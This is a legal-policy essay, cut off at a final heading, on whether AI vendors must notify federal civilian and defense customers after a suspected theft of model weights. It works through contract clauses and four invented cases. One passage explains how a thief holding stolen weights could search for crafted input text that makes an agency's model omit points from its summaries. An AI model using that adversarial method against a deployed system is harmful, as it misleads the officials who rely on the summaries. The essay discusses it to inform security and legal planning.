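# Duties of AI vendors to notify government customers after a suspected theft of model weights

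## Model weights, government customers and what a theft changes

Many government agencies pay private companies to use their AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. A duty to notify legally obliges the vendor to tell the agency that someone may have copied the weights. In the United States, this duty could come from the contract, from rules on security incidents, or from disclosure laws meant mainly for regulators and investors. Many of these rules depend on whether an incident harms government information or the systems that hold it, but the weights usually belong to the vendor and may be stored on a system that has never held government files.

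In a hypothetical case, a government agency uses a language model to summarize appeals against its decisions. The company that trained the model discovers that an intruder spent two weeks inside a research system holding a copy of the model's weights, and may have taken them. No appeal files are missing, and the model works as it did a month ago. It is not obvious whether the company has to tell the agency anything, or what the agency should do if it is told.

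### What weights are and where the copies sit

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the values it multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them in small steps to improve the output. The resulting weights are stored in a set of very large files, which take up terabytes for the most advanced models.

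Producing those files costs far more than using them. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the layers fit together. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

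A model in commercial use exists in several copies. The developer keeps one on or near the cluster that trained it, where researchers still use it for experiments. Others run on the servers that answer paying customers, often in a cloud company's data centers. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of even its unreleased models with one outside company, its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else reached its most capable models through a text interface. Government work can add another copy, because large cloud companies run separate regions for public-sector customers, with tighter access rules, and a model that answers queries inside such a region needs its weights there.

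Copies of a model's weights are identical unless someone has trained one of them further. A theft from the least guarded location therefore yields the same model that runs in the most guarded one, and an agency that has paid for a secure region has no control over the other locations. Nevo and colleagues' urgent recommendations include moving all copies onto a small number of monitored systems. In 2024, they found that the leading developers had not fully carried out these recommendations.

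### How weight theft differs from a data breach and from distillation

In an ordinary data breach, the intruder takes information about or belonging to someone, such as tax records, medical files or building plans. Notice has a fairly clear purpose, since the affected person or agency can change passwords, watch accounts or warn others. An intruder can steal model weights without taking any customer records, in which case the developer loses a trade secret but the customer's data is not exposed. The theft also does not alter the customer's copy of the model. To tamper with that copy, the intruder would need write access to the system that runs it, which would be a separate and in some ways worse breach.

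A theft of model weights may also expose agency data if the developer or agency has fine-tuned the model on the agency's files, that is, trained it further on that narrower set of material. Models can memorize passages of their training text and reproduce them later, so a patient thief may be able to extract parts of those files from the weights.

Distillation, unlike weight theft, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, as Johnson reported in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026). A distiller sends requests through the same interface as any customer, so it leaves traces on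 the developer's servers however well it disguises its accounts. The resulting model imitates the original but has different weights. Weight theft gives the thief the original model, and the developer has nothing further to observe once the copying is done.

### What a customer can lose when no data is missing

A company that hosts a model can cap the number of requests from an account, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs and close accounts that look suspicious. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies use several layers of monitoring to detect, prevent and report misuse, "with mixed success". These protections are not part of the weights, so a stolen copy comes without them. Nevo and colleagues consider it "eminently feasible" for someone who has the weights to abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring.

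Someone who wants a weak appeal to the agency to succeed could add a paragraph of specially chosen text to a draft, run it through the stolen copy, and revise the paragraph until the model's summary leaves out the weak point. An ordinary user of the model could do this too, but slowly and where the developer could see the attempts. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change in the input would shift the output, and a program can use those calculations to search many thousands of variants for one that works. Because the agency's model has the same weights, the finished text has a fair chance of working there on the first attempt, with no earlier failures in anyone's logs.

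Whether an input that misleads the stolen model will also mislead the agency's system is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the deployment. The agency will have given its model instructions that the thief may not know. It may also have its own filters, or an official who reads the appeal as well as the model's summary. These safeguards can make the input fail. The danger also shrinks once the agency moves to a version with substantially different weights, though perhaps not to nothing, since successive versions can have a good deal in common. After a theft, the agency can no longer assume, as it may have done without examining the assumption, that anyone experimenting on the model at length must use a machine that someone is watching. The theft does not by itself show that the agency's system is unsafe to use.

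I don't think a theft of model weights is necessarily an emergency, but I think vendors should still notify their government customers when they suspect one. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Agencies can use those models even though every hostile government can study them. If that is tolerable, it is hard to see why theft should be an emergency.

If a closed model's weights are stolen, outsiders can study it in much the same way as an open model. An agency that picks an open model knows about this exposure and can choose tasks and safeguards to suit, but an agency using a closed model has planned on outsiders not having the weights.

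### The public record of weight thefts

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of one of its models. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a developer could fail to notice a theft or choose not to disclose it.

The closest events on record are leaks. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that leading models of their day had leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. They cite press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. When weights are posted online, a customer can at least read about it. But a government that steals weights for its own use has strong reason to keep the theft secret, so the customer depends on the developer to report it.

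According to public accounts, several intrusions did not reach model weights. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from employees' conversations. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to CryptoSlate, citing the New York Times. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the intruder had obtained nothing about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. A developer that disclosed only thefts of customer or partner information would conclude that its government customers did not need to know about a theft of weights from a research system.

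Two incidents in 2026 involved kinds of access other than the theft of weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, recounts that in April a group of unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model on its developer's servers is less serious than having its weights. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three security researchers in India, who worked for the firm Hacktron AI, broke into OpenAI. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that they reached the company's private code, among other things. The break-in was a security test, and access to code is different from access to weights.

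Expert assessments suggest that a capable state could do more. Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, and judged that in most cases weakness to just one can be enough. They also defined five levels of security. Level 3 is meant to withstand roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend, as well as insiders with fewer resources; only higher levels are meant to protect against states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 that placed both companies at level 3 or just below. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. In its own August 2026 risk report, however, Anthropic excluded from the scope of its safeguards both sophisticated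 insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

### Who would have to tell whom

The company that first learns of a theft may have no contract with the agency. The developer trains the model and holds the original weights. The cloud host, which may be the developer or a separate company, owns the servers that run the model for the agency. The prime contractor signs the contract with the government and may be the developer, the cloud host, a reseller of software licenses or a firm that builds the model into a larger system. If an agency buys access to a developer's model from a reseller that buys it from a cloud host, news of a theft at the developer has to pass through both companies to reach the government, unless the contracts or another rule provide a shorter route. One way to oblige each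 company to pass the news on is a flow-down, a term that the prime contractor must impose on its subcontractors.

The agency's contracting officer can sign, change and end the contract, but may know little about AI security. The agency's security staff decide whether a system is safe enough to keep running and lead the response to incidents. They can usually act on the system faster than anyone can amend a contract, if they are told about the suspected theft. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and can warn other agencies that use the same model. A notice to one of these three does not automatically reach the other two.

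### Four invented cases

Small differences in where a theft happens and how much anyone can prove may change a vendor's duty to notify its government customers. The four hypothetical cases below isolate these differences. In each case, at least one federal agency uses the model in its daily work.

- Case A: an intruder copies the weights from the developer's research cluster. The cluster holds no government data and no agency has ever connected to it, but the same weights serve agencies elsewhere. This is the purest form of the problem, since the only link between the theft and the government is that the two sets of numbers are identical.
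- Case B: an intruder copies the weights from the government cloud region, which federal officials have reviewed and authorized for agency use. The agency's questions and the model's answers pass through the same region. Nobody has shown that the intruder read them, but anyone who got far enough to copy the weights may have been able to, and investigators will have to check.
- Case C: an intruder copies a version of the model that has been fine-tuned on one agency's data. The original files are untouched. The weights may nevertheless contain fragments of them, so the agency may have lost information without losing a document. Other agencies that use the general version are in a different position from this one.
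- Case D: the developer finds signs of an intruder on systems that store weights, but no proof that the weights left. Terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and a complete record of outgoing traffic might settle the matter. The record may have gaps, however, or the intruder may have deleted part of it, and the investigation could go on for months while the agency continues to use the model.

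## Civilian contracts and the federal definition of an incident

A civilian agency's right to be notified of any of these four thefts comes mainly from its contract, and federal contracts tend to take the term "incident" from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). FISMA makes the head of each agency responsible for securing the agency's information. Its duties fall on agencies, so its definition applies to a vendor only when a contract clause refers to it. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs government-wide contracts that other agencies use to buy software. Its March and June 2026 drafts of a clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001 (the GSA clause), referred to the FISMA definition.

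### What counts as an incident

Section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 of the United States Code defines an incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or of information itself. An event is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

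"Jeopardizes" sets a low threshold, because an event can put confidentiality at risk before any information is lost. An intruder's gaining the ability to read a secret file arguably meets it, even if the intruder never copies the file. "Without lawful authority" excludes a developer that publishes its own weights, but covers outside hackers and employees who exceed their permissions.

Copying weights affects only their confidentiality, since the original files stay intact and in use. FISMA defines confidentiality as preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, which expressly includes protecting proprietary information. A theft can therefore meet the federal definition of an incident even if the vendor's proprietary information is all that is exposed.

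A vendor's model is less obviously "information". FISMA takes its general vocabulary from section 3502 of the same title, which does not define "information" by itself but defines "data" as recorded information, regardless of form or medium. The White House budget office's Circular A-130, the main policy on managing federal information, describes information as any representation of knowledge, including in numerical form. A file of several hundred billion numbers fits both descriptions fairly well. Compiled software, like weights, is not read by anyone and is useful only when it runs, yet security staff treat its theft as a loss of confidentiality. Those features therefore need not make weights closer to a machine than to a record.

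Even if the objection succeeded, the intruder would still have compromised an "information system", which Section 3502 defines as a discrete set of information resources organized to collect, process, maintain, use or share information, among other things. A research cluster plainly fits that description. Neither definition requires the government to own the system or to have stored anything on it.

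The part of the definition about violations is even easier to satisfy. Breaking into a company's computers is a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An employee who steals the weights has surely violated the employer's security policy, and Congress did not specify whose policies count.

Read literally, the definition therefore covers all four cases. Case D is included even though nobody can prove that the weights were taken, because the intruder's presence on the system is enough to meet the definition.

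### The broad reading and the narrow one

On a broad reading, a contract clause that uses this definition adopts it in full, so any loss of confidentiality at the vendor is an incident, wherever it happens. On a narrow reading, the term applies only within the limits of the statute it came from. FISMA makes agencies responsible for information collected or maintained by them or on their behalf, and for systems operated by them or by contractors on their behalf. The cluster in Case A serves the developer's own research. Nobody runs it for an agency, and the agency's security staff would not have considered it their responsibility.

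A practical argument also supports the narrow reading. Employees of a large cloud company presumably break its acceptable use policy every day, and on the broad reading the company would have to report each violation to its government customers as an incident. Those reports would be useless to contracting officers, and it is hard to believe that GSA wanted them.

This argument shows that the word needs some limit, but not that the limit has to be government data. The word could instead cover only events that affect the product the agency is using, which would include a theft of the model's weights and exclude a stolen laptop in the sales office. That would be a sensible rule, but neither FISMA nor the GSA drafts set that limit, and a vendor that preferred to stay silent could easily point that out.

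The choice between the readings therefore depends heavily on the wording around the definition in a particular clause. GSA changed that wording between March and June.

### From the March draft to the final clause

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had the wider reporting trigger. It required the contractor or its service provider to report "any confirmed or suspected incident", as FISMA defines the term, within 72 hours of discovery. The report had to go to CISA, through an online form, and to the contracting officer and any other contacts the government had named. It had to cover, as far as the vendor knew, the nature and scope of the incident, the data potentially affected, the immediate remedial steps, a timeline for resolution and measures to prevent another incident. The vendor then had to provide daily updates until the incident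 was over.

GSA did not mention government data in that trigger, but a few lines later it required vendors to keep logs and forensic images for at least 90 days after "a security incident involving Government Data". Lawyers usually assume that a drafter who includes a limit in one sentence and omits it from a nearby one did so on purpose. On that assumption, the March draft supports the broad reading, and a developer with a direct GSA contract would have had to report Case A.

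GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, quotes most of the new incident paragraph. The paragraph kept the 72-hour deadline, the daily updates, the CISA form and the 90-day rule for logs. It dropped the words "confirmed or suspected" and covered only incidents "affecting any contractors, including Third-party entities, handling Government Data".

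That phrase is ambiguous, and the outcome of Case A depends on how it is read. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's summary, paraphrases it as an incident affecting the handling of government data. If that is right, a theft from a cluster with no government data on it does not qualify. But grammatically, "handling Government Data" in the draft describes the contractors. An incident would then qualify if it affected a company that handles such data, even if it affected a part of the company that does not.

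The software industry read it the second way. BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that a contractor would apparently have to report an incident even after confirming that it had not affected the customer's data. This is also a fair description of Case A, where the developer handles government data because it answers agencies' queries on one set of servers, but the intruder stole the weights from another.

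Even this reading leaves out some thefts of weights that an agency uses. Suppose the developer licenses its weights to a cloud host, which runs the model in a government region and never passes the agency's questions back. The developer then handles no government data, so the June wording would not cover it if someone stole the same weights from its research cluster.

The Coalition also pointed out that FISMA's definition concerns cybersecurity in general and that GSA had not explained what would make an incident specific to AI. To reduce duplicate reporting, it asked for a separate category with criteria suited to the risks of language models. Such a category would also have been the natural place to say whether copying a model counts as an incident.

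GSA then issued the clause in memo RGO-2026-01 as a class deviation, which changes an agency's buying rules for a whole class of contracts before a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). GSA also planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts, in an update scheduled for November 6 (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). An agency that signed its contract before October and has not amended it does not have the clause.

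The June incident paragraph may not have survived. Will's account covers the final terms on suspension, liability, subcontractors and changes to the model, but does not mention incident reporting. GSA told her that it had revised the clause partly to reduce duplicated compliance work, and duplication was the Coalition's main complaint about the incident paragraph. Anyone with a live contract needs to check in the memo itself whether the trigger still refers to FISMA, includes suspected incidents, and requires a connection to government data.

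GSA's other revisions narrowed the clause. The June version required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours, while the final version, as Wiley describes it, requires notice only of a material violation. The terms that prime contractors must pass down now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will quotes a comment from the chipmaker Nvidia that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." If GSA applied the same principle to incidents, the final clause would cover a theft of weights only where government data was also at risk.

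The final clause also applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools. It generally does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI, so an agency whose consultants draft reports with a chatbot has no claim under the clause if someone steals that chatbot's weights.

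### Custom models, weakened safeguards and trade secrets

A theft might also trigger other parts of the GSA clause besides the incident paragraph, most plausibly the rules on models made for the government. GSA's March draft defined "Custom Developments" to include changes to a model from training or fine-tuning it specifically for the government under the contract. The government would own these changes, and the vendor would have to keep them for the government's exclusive use and treat custom models as the government's confidential information. The Coalition's quotations from the June draft show that it kept those handling rules.

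In Case C, the government therefore owns at least the part of the stolen weights that fine-tuning added and has a contractual right to its confidentiality, so the weights are not just the vendor's trade secret. Even the narrow reading of "incident" should cover them, because the vendor holds them on the agency's behalf. The government's ownership does not by itself require the vendor to notify the agency, but it removes the vendor's main excuse for not doing so.

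The ownership term has limits because the vendor keeps the base model. Engineers can store fine-tuning either as a complete new set of weights or as a small add-on file that adjusts the base weights when the model runs. A thief who takes the complete set takes the government's property along with the vendor's, but one who takes the base weights without the add-on has only what the thief in Case A has. The vendor would need to know which files the intruder reached before it could say which agency, if any, had lost its own property.

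The drafts also prohibited vendors from using government data to train models without permission. If an investigation into a theft showed that a vendor had fine-tuned its general model on an agency's files without permission, the vendor would have to report that as a breach of the clause, regardless of what it concluded about the theft.

A new term in the final clause may help in a different way. GSA defined "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, or that support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can qualify together even if none does alone. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed much the same test. The definition matters in Case B because an intruder in the government region might have seen only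 the times, volumes and types of requests. Those records could still show, for example, that an agency had begun to process an unusual number of appeals from one industry, so the vendor could not safely dismiss them as technical data.

General-purpose weights do not fit this definition because they would exist even if the government had never bought the model. The final clause also excludes a vendor's independently developed intellectual property from its definition of model outputs, which makes it even harder to argue that the weights are government data.

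The change notice is another possible basis for a duty to notify. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases biased output, reduces "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the model less accurate or less truthful. Earlier versions of this term appeared in both drafts, and Will confirms that it is in the final clause.

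A theft makes guardrails easier to defeat, because the thief can practice attacks in private. An agency could therefore argue that its safeguards have become less effective and that it should have had notice within a week. But this stretches the word "change", because the theft changes only what an outsider knows, not the agency's model. The March draft also required the notice to describe the change, its purpose and how the vendor had evaluated it, which makes sense for a software update but little sense for a theft.

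A vendor's response to a theft is more likely than the theft itself to trigger the notice requirement, since the developer might tighten its filters, retrain the model or replace it early. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft required 30 days' warning of planned material changes and immediate notice of emergency or unplanned ones. Its list of what the notice had to contain includes the affected systems, the limitations and the options for reversing the change, but not the change's purpose. An agency could therefore receive prompt notice that its model was about to change without learning why. The March draft required the vendor to state the purpose, and an honest account of it would have revealed the theft.

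The June draft's protection for trade secrets would be a weak defense for a vendor that didn't report a theft. Letson and colleagues report that contractors did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes this as an exception to the duty to provide documentation. A vendor can tell an agency which model somebody copied, when, and from what kind of system without revealing any of the model's parameters. The exception might justify leaving out details of the model's architecture or the vendor's defenses, but an agency can decide what to do without most of those.

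### Contracts without the GSA clause

Most civilian contracts are subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general rulebook for purchasing. Its basic cybersecurity clause, FAR 52.204-21, lists 15 safeguards for contractor systems that hold federal contract information. Federal contract information is nonpublic information that the government provides, or that the contractor generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. The safeguards include limiting access to authorized users and keeping protection against malicious code up to date.

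The clause does not require the contractor to report incidents to the agency. One safeguard does require it to "identify, report, and correct" flaws in its systems, but this covers defects such as unpatched software and does not name a recipient in the government. A commercial model's weights would rarely be federal contract information anyway, because the developer made them for the market. Weights that the developer fine-tuned for one agency are more likely to qualify. Even then, the clause would require the developer to protect the weights but not to tell the agency if that protection failed.

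The government proposed to fill this gap in October 2023, in FAR Case 2021-017. Under the proposed rule, contractors that supplied information and communications technology would have had to report to CISA within eight hours of discovering that a security incident might have occurred, and update the report every 72 hours until they had dealt with the incident. The proposal expanded FISMA's definition of an incident, and it covered incidents involving the product itself or the information system used to develop or provide it. A research cluster that trained the agency's model is a system used to develop the product, so the rule would have covered Case A regardless of where the government's data was.

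The proposal does not seem to have become law. The Coalition's August 2026 list of overlapping reporting rules for federal contractors did not include it. The Coalition did expect FAR provisions on incidents involving controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. Those provisions would do little to help an agency if only the vendor's own weights were stolen.

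Any remaining duty to notify comes from the vendor's own terms. Enterprise agreements for AI services commonly put breach notice in a data-processing addendum, a form that draws heavily on European privacy law. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to notify that customer of a breach of that data without undue delay. Addenda based on this rule promise notice when somebody gains access to personal data, or sometimes to anything the customer has submitted. The vendor's weights are neither, so the vendor in Case A can comply with the addendum without notifying the customer.

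OpenAI followed the same logic in 2023 when it decided against announcing an intrusion because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. An agency could ask for a broader promise, but it may not get one. The Coalition told GSA that companies that resell or build on the major providers' models cannot impose government terms on those providers, which use standard terms that they do not negotiate. A small agency buying directly might have the same difficulty. The GSA clause overrides conflicting commercial terms where it applies, but for events it does not cover, the agency has to rely on the vendor's own terms.

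### The four cases

The agency in Case A cannot count on being told of the theft. The theft fits the wording of FISMA's definition of an incident, and the March draft would probably have required a report. Under the June wording, the duty to report depends on whether the developer handles government data anywhere and whether BSA's or Venable's reading of the trigger is correct. If the final incident paragraph is tied to government data as closely as GSA's other revisions are, the developer has no duty to report. The basic FAR clause and ordinary commercial terms do not create one either.

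In Case B the vendor would have to report the intrusion under either draft, and a final clause that dropped this case would have little left to cover. The intruder copied the weights from a system that handles government data, so the data's confidentiality is in jeopardy even if nobody can show that the intruder read it. Federal procedures for authorized cloud services may also require a report, and may take priority over the contract's procedures. The agency should still read the notice carefully, because a vendor that thinks of the event as a possible data breach may write at length about the agency's files and barely mention the model. The March draft's request for the "nature and scope" of the incident would have been broad enough to include the weights, and an agency that receives a vague report should ask about them directly.

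In Case C, customers' claims to notice differ. The agency whose data went into the fine-tuning has a strong claim if its contract includes the drafts' custom-model terms, because it owns part of what the thief took and its files may be recoverable from the rest. Without those terms, it can still argue that the weights contain its information. The vendor may reply that nobody has extracted any, and that reply might succeed under an addendum that promises notice only of actual access to customer data. Agencies that use the general version are in the same position as the agency in Case A, even though the thief now has most of their model.

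Case D depends mainly on which systems the intruder entered. If they also carried government data, the vendor should treat it like Case B. If they held only the developer's own work, the agency has no better claim to notice than in Case A. The lack of proof that the weights were copied matters less than vendors may suppose, because an intruder with access to the weights has already jeopardized their confidentiality. The March draft also expressly covered suspected incidents. GSA removed that phrase in June, which gives a vendor some room to wait, but only while it is unsure that anyone broke in. Under a typical commercial addendum, the vendor could wait much longer, until it had evidence that the intruder had reached the customer's data, and in this case that evidence may never turn up.

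## Defense contracts and the 72-hour cyber incident report

Military customers have a firmer right to notice than civilian ones, but it mainly covers intrusions into systems that hold defense information. The main rule is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) (the defense clause), which is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department of Defense's additions to the FAR. The clause defines an incident about as broadly as FISMA does, but a separate provision limits which incidents a contractor must report, so its scope is less open to dispute than that of the GSA drafts.

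### Which incidents a contractor must report

The clause defines a "cyber incident" as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on an information system or the information in it. A "compromise" occurs when information reaches unauthorized persons, or when someone violates a system's security policy and may have disclosed, altered, destroyed or lost something, or copied information to unauthorized media.

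The word "may" makes proof of copying unnecessary. An intruder who reached the files holding a model's weights and could have taken them has caused a compromise, even if the traffic logs are inconclusive. Much of the clause's present wording dates from a final rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016). Officials kept "or potentially" in the definition, although several companies had asked them to delete it because it would make them report events that had not harmed any protected information.

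The reference to computer networks leaves a small gap, because an employee who steals the weights by pulling a storage drive out of a rack, instead of downloading them over the company's network, has arguably not used a network.

A contractor must report a cyber incident that affects a "covered contractor information system" or the covered defense information on it. Such a system is unclassified, is owned by the contractor or operated by or for it, and processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. The contractor must also report an incident that affects its ability to provide "operationally critical support", which means certain transport and logistics services.

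The clause covers incidents that affect either the system or the information on it, so a vendor that keeps a model's weights on the same system as the Department's documents must report an intruder who took the weights without opening a document. The clause does not apply to a system that holds no covered defense information, however valuable the weights on it are.

### From discovery to forensic analysis

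A contractor that discovers a reportable incident must look for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information. It must identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts, and examine other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. The review could include a research cluster if the intruder moved there from a covered system, but the contractor would be searching the cluster for defense information rather than for signs that someone had stolen the model weights.

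The contractor must also report within 72 hours of discovery, through an online portal called DIBNet. Filing requires a digital certificate approved by the Department, so it would help a developer new to defense work to get one in advance. Officials explained in 2016 that a contractor with incomplete information should report what it has within the 72 hours and follow up as it learns more.

The report goes to the Department of Defense's Cyber Crime Center, which forwards it to the contracting officer named on the form. According to the Department, that officer must then notify the offices whose contracts the form lists. The vendor therefore files once, and the Department is responsible for passing the news from its security specialists to the people who use the model.

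The clause treats the report as information created for the Department, so the Department can release it for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal limits and to protections for the contractor's proprietary information. A civilian agency that uses the same model might learn of a theft this way even if its own contract gives it no right to notice, though the Department does not have to warn it.

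The contractor must preserve images of all known affected systems, along with relevant monitoring and packet capture data (recordings of network traffic), for at least 90 days after submitting the report. This gives the Department time to request the material or decline it. The traffic recordings could also help show whether someone took the weights.

If the Department asks, the contractor must give it access to any further information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis. When companies complained in 2016 that this power had no clear limit, officials replied that the underlying statutes concern whether Department information was taken and, if so, what information. A vendor might therefore resist a request that was only about its own weights. But the clause itself does not contain that limit, and an investigator looking for stolen defense files would probably need the same traffic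 records as one looking for stolen weights.

The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, has tried to make reporting less risky for contractors. Its current rules, in *Class Deviation* (2026), forbid officials from treating a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. A vendor that is unsure whether a theft of weights qualifies as a reportable incident therefore has less reason to stay silent.

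### Whether weights are covered defense information

If weights are covered defense information, any unclassified contractor system that stores them is a covered system, and the contractor must report a theft from it. This would bring many research clusters under the clause.

Information must meet two conditions to qualify. First, it must be controlled technical information, or another kind of information in the government's registry of controlled unclassified information, that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires to be protected. Second, either the Department must have supplied it and identified it in the contract, or the contractor must have developed, used or stored it "in support of the performance of the contract".

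The case for including weights begins with the definition of technical information, which covers technical data and computer software. The Department of Defense lists data sets, executable code and source code among its examples. A file of learned numbers is a data set in the ordinary sense, and the program that runs the model can't work without it. To be controlled, technical information must have a military or space application. A model that helps officers plan operations has one, even if its developer built it for office work. The information must also be linked to the contract, and the developer or host clearly uses the deployed copy to perform that contract.

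The definition does not mention who paid, which weakens the objection a developer is likely to raise first, that it made the model for the commercial market with its own money. Private funding matters a great deal under other DFARS clauses, but those cover the government's license to use a contractor's data, not how the data must be secured. In 2016 one commenter suggested excluding a contractor's own information that it does not deliver to the government, but officials did not add the exclusion. The definition of technical information borrows its terms from a clause on noncommercial products, but it applies whether or not the contract includes that clause.

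The better objection is that no government rule controls the weights. The definition requires controls that come from law, regulation or government-wide policy, but a developer keeps its weights secret for business reasons. Controlled technical information must also meet the criteria for one of the Department's distribution statements B through F, the labels that restrict who may receive a technical document. The weights of a general-purpose model that a company trained for all its customers would not normally meet those criteria.

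The registry's other categories do not obviously make model weights controlled unclassified information. One category, proprietary business information, describes weights well, but the Department of War's certification program defines controlled unclassified information as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for the government or on its behalf. A trade secret that a company created for itself and keeps on its own computers does not meet that definition.

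Export control is another category in the registry, and some developers may hold weights that are subject to export rules. Officials wrote in 2016 that protecting export-controlled information related to the Department's work does not imply that "the same information, not related to the DoD activity" needs protection as covered defense information. By that reasoning, the copy of the weights that serves the Department could be covered while an identical copy on the research cluster is not. The distinction makes sense for an engineering drawing that a company also uses in its civilian business, but it works badly for weights, because a thief who steals either copy gets the same model.

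A commercial model's weights are therefore probably not covered defense information, at least on the developer's own research systems. Weights that a developer fine-tunes for the Department are more likely to be covered. If the developer trains them on controlled technical documents to perform a military task, it develops them in support of the contract, and they may reproduce passages from controlled material. The missing label on the new file would be a weak excuse for not protecting it, since the 2016 rule makes contractors share responsibility for recognizing covered information that they develop themselves. A contracting officer could remove most of the doubt by stating in the contract that fine-tuned weights need this protection.

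### Operationally critical support

The other trigger is an incident that affects a contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support. This means supplies or services that the government has designated as critical for airlift, sealift, intermodal transport or logistics essential to deploying or sustaining forces in a contingency. The Department of Defense describes this support as an activity, not a type of information. The contractor must report such an incident even if it involves no covered defense information or covered systems.

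This provision could cover a model that schedules military cargo flights if the contract identified the service as operationally critical, but not a model that drafts personnel memos, even if its users considered it essential. The designation has to appear in the contract or order, so an agency cannot add it after a theft.

Copying the weights does not stop the model from working, so even with a designation, a vendor could fairly argue that it can schedule as many flights as before the theft. The Department might reply by citing the 2016 explanation, which includes "potentially adverse" effects on the ability to provide support. An enemy could use the weights to prepare shipping data that made the model misroute supplies, so the theft has arguably made the service less dependable. But this reading stretches the provision, which Congress and the Department seem to have written to cover disruptions.

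The argument is easier to make when the intruder was on the servers that deliver the service, since someone who could copy the weights there may also have been able to alter or delete them. The vendor must also report if it takes the scheduling model offline to investigate, because the incident has then affected its ability to perform.

### Off-the-shelf purchases

The Department does not put the clause in contracts that are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. In 2016 one commenter asked for an exemption for commercial items in general, but officials granted only this narrower one. Federal purchasing rules define an off-the-shelf item, roughly, as an item of supply that sells in substantial quantities commercially and that the government buys unmodified.

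The exemption for off-the-shelf items fits best when the Department buys an unmodified product and runs it on its own computers. A standard chatbot subscription may not qualify, because a model that runs on the vendor's servers looks more like a service than an item of supply. A contract that includes a modified version or substantial integration work is not "solely" for off-the-shelf items.

The exemption makes no practical difference in many purchases, because a vendor that never receives covered defense information would have little to report even with the clause in its contract. It matters when an office buys a standard product without the clause and staff then paste controlled documents into the product. A later theft from the vendor's servers could expose defense information, and the clause would not require the vendor to report it.

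### Other transaction agreements

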